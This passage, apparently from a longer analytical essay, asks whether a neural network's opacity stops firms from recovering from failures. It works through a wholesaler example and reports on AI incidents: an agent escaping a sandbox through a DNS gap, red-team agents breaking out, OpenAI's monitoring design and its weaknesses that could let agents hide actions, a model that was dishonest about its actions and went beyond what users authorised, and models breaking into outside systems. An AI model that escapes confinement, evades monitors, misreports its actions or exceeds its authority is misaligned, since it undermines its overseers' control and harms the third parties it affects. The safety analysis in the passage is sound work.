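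Firms can also limit exposure after the release by keeping services separate. In Ranganathan and colleagues' study, 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. Like a staged release, separation gives engineers time by slowing the loss. It also leaves healthy endpoints to which they can redirect traffic.

### The fault that remains

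A defender of the third premise can object that these responses limit the harm without correcting the fault, so the failure may return. This happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, when staff erased the agents' message board by rebuilding a shared service and the agents made a new one. The GPT-4o rollback took the sycophantic weights out of use but did not change the training process that had produced them. If OpenAI had not investigated further, its next update could have had the same fault.

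Reverting a change does not always end an incident. Ghosh and colleagues report that engineers at Meta ended some incidents by reverting a change or shifting traffic, but had to repair data or retrain a model to end others. The paper gives no count of each kind.

The objection is correct about repair, but it establishes only that somebody will usually need an explanation eventually. The third premise needs more than this, because it has to make the explanation necessary before the recovery window ends. A mitigation that works replaces that deadline with a later one. Let H be the time for which the mitigation remains good enough. The firm then has to satisfy a second condition after the first:

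explanation + repair < H

The wholesaler needs ten days to explain the fault and one day to retrain the network. There is easily time for both if last month's network stays accurate enough for six weeks, but not if the rollback happens five days before the Christmas orders and the older network's training data includes no Christmas. If the system were a readable program whose fault took 8 hours to explain, the staff could still repair it in time. Opacity can therefore decide the outcome even after a successful rollback, which partly restores the original argument.

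But H is easier to extend than W because the staff can follow one mitigation with another. Before Christmas, they could replace the older network with last year's orders, adjusted by hand. Each step reduces accuracy somewhat and adds some work, and a firm that had to repeat it every week would soon want a proper repair.

A firm might reasonably never look for the cause of a minor fault. If the failure returns once a month and costs €2,000 each time before the staff roll back, and an investigation would cost €30,000, the investigation pays for itself only after 15 months. The wholesaler may have replaced the network by then. This calculation assumes that the firm can bear the loss from each recurrence, which would not be true of a failure that could injure someone.

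Mitigation can also help explain a failure. In Ghosh and colleagues' account of incident response at Meta, a rollback that fails to restore service is evidence that the change was not the only cause. A successful rollback suggests that the change was the cause, though the failure may have stopped at the same time by coincidence.

A quick response can destroy evidence, as when a restart clears a machine's memory. Google therefore tells engineers to preserve records such as logs while they restore service. The wholesaler's staff should save the weights, sales data and settings before they roll back, so that they can replay the failure afterwards.

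## When the cause must be known first

Rolling back a faulty component requires a sound earlier version, replacing it requires a working substitute, and shutting it down requires a safe way to do without it. If none of these is available, staff may have to find the cause of a failure before they can stop it.

### No sound version to return to

A rollback fails if every saved version has the same fault. Suppose the wholesaler trained its network on sales from ten years in which the temperature never rose above 34 degrees. The forecast is now 39 degrees, and the network orders far too much yoghurt because it extends a rising trend well beyond its data. Last month's version learned from the same summers, so it makes the same error. The fault was there from the start, but no input had triggered it.

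A rollback also fails if the world has changed. If a rival chain closes and its customers move to the wholesaler's shops, the current network underestimates demand, and older networks were trained on even less data about the new demand. The average of recent sales is also too low. An experienced buyer could probably set tolerable orders by hand for 20 products, but not for 20,000.

Ordinary software can have this problem too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version, so for months even the newest release had the flaw.

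### A substitute that shares the fault

If a language model that a firm rents fails, switching to another supplier may not help, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would agree a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of shared errors, against 13% by chance.

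Choosing a model from a different company made little difference on the first set. Kim and colleagues estimated statistically that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss, and that a common developer adds only 2 percentage points. Accuracy matters more, because the expected agreement rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A firm that switched from one to the other would have kept nearly all its errors.

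Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

The firm also needs to know how often the new model is wrong where the old one was. Suppose the wholesaler's model has misread 100 emails from suppliers, and a rival model misreads 40 of the same ones. Switching corrects the other 60. The firm could instead run both models and have a person check every email on which they disagree. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 40 emails they both misread, 24 misread emails still get through. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, one third of the time, about 13 would.

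Another model often has the right answer, but it can be hard to tell which one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Some other model was therefore right on about five in six of the questions the best model missed. Yet a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The firm also can't safely ask a language model to approve the substitute. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct.

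These results come from language models answering test questions and may not carry over to sales forecasts. But they suggest that a good substitute should work differently from the original, not merely come from another company. Repeating last week's order can't reproduce a flaw in the weights, though it may still depend on the same corrupt sales feed.

### Effects that have left the component

Rolling back a network does not change the outputs it has already sent to other systems. Suppose the wholesaler's network also reads use-by dates from delivery notes and writes them into the stock database. After a faulty update, it sometimes swaps the day and the month. The staff roll it back within an hour of noticing, but by then it has written 6,000 dates, and other programs have used them to set prices and plan deliveries. Restoring last week's database would also erase a week of correct entries.

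The staff can check all 6,000 dates against the delivery notes without knowing what went wrong, which takes 200 hours at two minutes each. If they know that the network swapped the day and month, they can skip every date that would be impossible when reversed, such as 25 March, and every date that would stay the same, such as 4 April. That leaves 132 of the 365 days in a year, or about 2,170 records and 72 hours. Finishing sooner saves stock if some of the food is due to expire in the meantime. Staff can discover the swap by comparing a few dozen records, without knowing which weights were responsible.

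Payments are harder to reverse, because the recipient has to return the money. Faulty outputs can also enter the training data of a later model, which is how the goblin habit continued after the setting that had encouraged it was gone. When the component is an agent, staff may not have a list of what it changed. In October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had stopped the agents but was still reviewing its models' past activity, and had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents.

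### When stopping costs as much as the failure

A shutdown is useful only if it does less harm than the failure. Suppose a network plans 500 deliveries a day to hospitals and care homes and sends 25 of them to the wrong address, which costs €20,000. Without the network, staff can plan only 300 deliveries a day, and the 200 missing deliveries cost €40,000, so it is cheaper to leave the faulty network running.

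More knowledge would give the staff a better option. If they found that the network confuses two depots with similar postcodes, they could check only the deliveries from those depots by hand. They might see this pattern in a list of the wrong addresses. If the errors had no visible pattern, they would have to look for the mechanism while losing €20,000 a day.

A firm that finds stopping expensive may also demand a firmer diagnosis before it stops. The third premise can then become true through company policy, even if the shutdown itself requires no diagnosis. OpenAI did stop, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from its stricter security after the Hugging Face attack. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of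 a second pause, in September, when it called for common standards that would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

### Several faults at once

If two faults each produce the same symptom, undoing only one appears to have no effect. Suppose the wholesaler has made ten changes since its orders were last correct, and two of them independently cause bad orders. The staff reverse each change in turn, restoring it before they try the next, and the orders stay wrong all ten times. They may conclude that none of the changes caused the problem. If they then reverse two changes at a time, they might have to try 45 pairs to find the two causes.

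Searching through dated versions works better. Staff can find the earlier of the two faults, remove it, and search again for the other. This requires a failure that repeats reliably, which Anthropic did not always have in August 2025. Comparing platforms would not have helped much either, because Anthropic reports that the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

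Restoring the last version that worked removes all the recent faults at once, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did. A complete rollback can therefore work when overlapping faults make a selective one fail, but it still fails if one of the faults is older than the restored version.

### A correct diagnosis that was incomplete

One of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 had existed since at least December 2024. Engineers noticed then that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero, although the model should always choose that token at zero. They added a workaround for this case, which worked for about eight months.

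In August 2025 they traced the problem to rounding. Claude calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable. In a simplified version, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4012, and another rounds the same value to 0.401. If the program keeps only tokens whose probability is at least 0.4012, it discards the most probable token because its rounded value is below that limit.

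This diagnosis was correct, and engineers had a short program that reproduced the error. They rewrote the code to fix the rounding, then removed the workaround because they believed they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler defect in the approximate search for likely tokens, and after its removal customers received the wrong results.

The engineers had explained the symptom they saw in December, but not everything that the workaround was suppressing. A correct but incomplete diagnosis can be more dangerous than a wrong one, which people often discover when the repair fails. If the diagnosis is only incomplete, the repair still passes tests of the known fault, and people then have a good reason to remove the workaround.

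A firm can reduce this risk by leaving a workaround in place after the repair and logging each time it changes an output. If the repair is complete, the log should stay empty. The wholesaler could do this with its limit on order size. If the limit still blocks orders after the staff have corrected the sales feed, there is probably another fault.

Anthropic protected its customers without waiting for the compiler to be repaired. It rolled back the new code and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which engineers found was no longer prohibitively slow. The compiler's developers could then work on the deeper defect without Anthropic's users waiting for a fix.

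### Restarting

Staff can stop a system once they believe that continuing would be worse, but before restarting it they need a reason to expect that the failure will not return, or that it will do little harm if it does. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much longer the decision to restart can take.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What it required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
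| Use of its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, after the Hugging Face attack | Varied; some Astra work was still paused on 18 August | Safe conditions for each workload, such as stronger isolation |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
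| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, including more evidence that models behave as intended |
| The run in which an agent reached the internet on 20 September | Permanently | Not applicable |
| All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks by testers |

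The two-week pause had ended by 26 August, when METR and Redwood published their explanation of the Hugging Face attack. The largest run restarted two days later, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to the new requirements, not to the explanation. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The September pause began with a training task that required an agent to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI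 Models* states that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI took 11 days to resume training, by its own count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This count evidently starts on the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so the wider pause may have been several days shorter.

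OpenAI had based the training on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the argument had two assumptions: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident proved the first assumption false, so OpenAI had to repair the argument before it could train again.

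Closing only the DNS gap would have repeated the mistake of acting on an incomplete diagnosis. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. The company fixed these weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It says the agents found no route that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, which is weaker than claiming that no route exists.

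None of these conditions required anyone to explain why the agent had tried to escape. The reward signal had correctly penalised the attempt, so there was no obvious mistake in the rewards. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour. It needed an explanation of the network filter, which engineers could read, but giving up the model meant it did not have to explain the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on confinement during research because it cannot yet fully trust its models' training to prevent harm.

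Starting again from an earlier stage works only if the fault entered after that stage. In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was sometimes dishonest about its actions and went beyond what users had authorised, but it treated this as a separate case from the pause. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hoped to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning. A new run may avoid the problem if the earlier reinforcement learning caused it, but the problem may come back if the tendency was already in the base model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

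A developer can apply the same conditions before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress.

The wholesaler can't confine its network in this way, because the network is useful only if its predictions become orders. The wholesaler can instead let the network make predictions that nobody acts on and compare them with actual sales. If the failure was frequent, a trial without failures is good evidence that the fault is gone. But if the fault is still there and causes a failure on one day in 500, the chance of seeing no failure in a 30-day trial is 0.998^30, or 94%. The trial would have to last about 1,500 days to bring that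 chance down to 5%.

Replaying the input that caused the failure is much quicker, but a retrained network may pass that test and still fail on similar inputs. For a rare and damaging failure, an explanation may therefore be the only practical way to decide that a restart is safe. If the staff know that temperatures above 34 degrees cause the failure, they can test the network on data from hundreds of hot days in an afternoon, or use it only on cooler days.

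### Failures that nobody notices in time

An unnoticed failure is a different problem, because the time to contain it runs out before diagnosis begins. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into outside systems during some of them. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Even an instant explanation of the models' behavior would have come too late to prevent those intrusions.

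Opacity contributes to such cases when a network's wrong answers look plausible, but the remedy is better detection. OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. This process can take up to an hour, which may be too slow for a window of less than an hour.

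Monitoring can itself have faults. On 22 October 2026, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The argument in a narrower form

The original argument covered moderately coupled systems in general. A narrower version survives, in which a firm loses its recovery window because of a network's opacity if three conditions hold together:

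1. Staff notice the failure early enough that, with a readable component, they could explain and correct it in time.
2. Explaining the network and then correcting the failure takes longer than the window.
3. No response that skips the explanation would limit the loss at an acceptable cost.

With the figures from the worked case, the first two conditions restrict the argument to windows between 14.5 and 246.5 hours (about ten days). The third excludes most of the remaining systems, because usually at least one response is still available. If no earlier version is sound, a substitute may work. If the substitute shares the fault, staff may be able to stop the system. The heat wave case could meet all three conditions. The yoghurt has a three-day window, every saved network makes the same error, recent sales are a poor guide, and there are too many products to order by hand. If empty shelves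 would cost as much as the waste, stopping the orders wouldn't help either.

Once a mitigation succeeds, the window becomes the time it remains good enough. If the repair takes a day and the mitigation lasts between 32 hours and 11 days, the explanation determines the outcome, unless staff can extend the mitigation with another stopgap or show by testing alone that a restart is safe.
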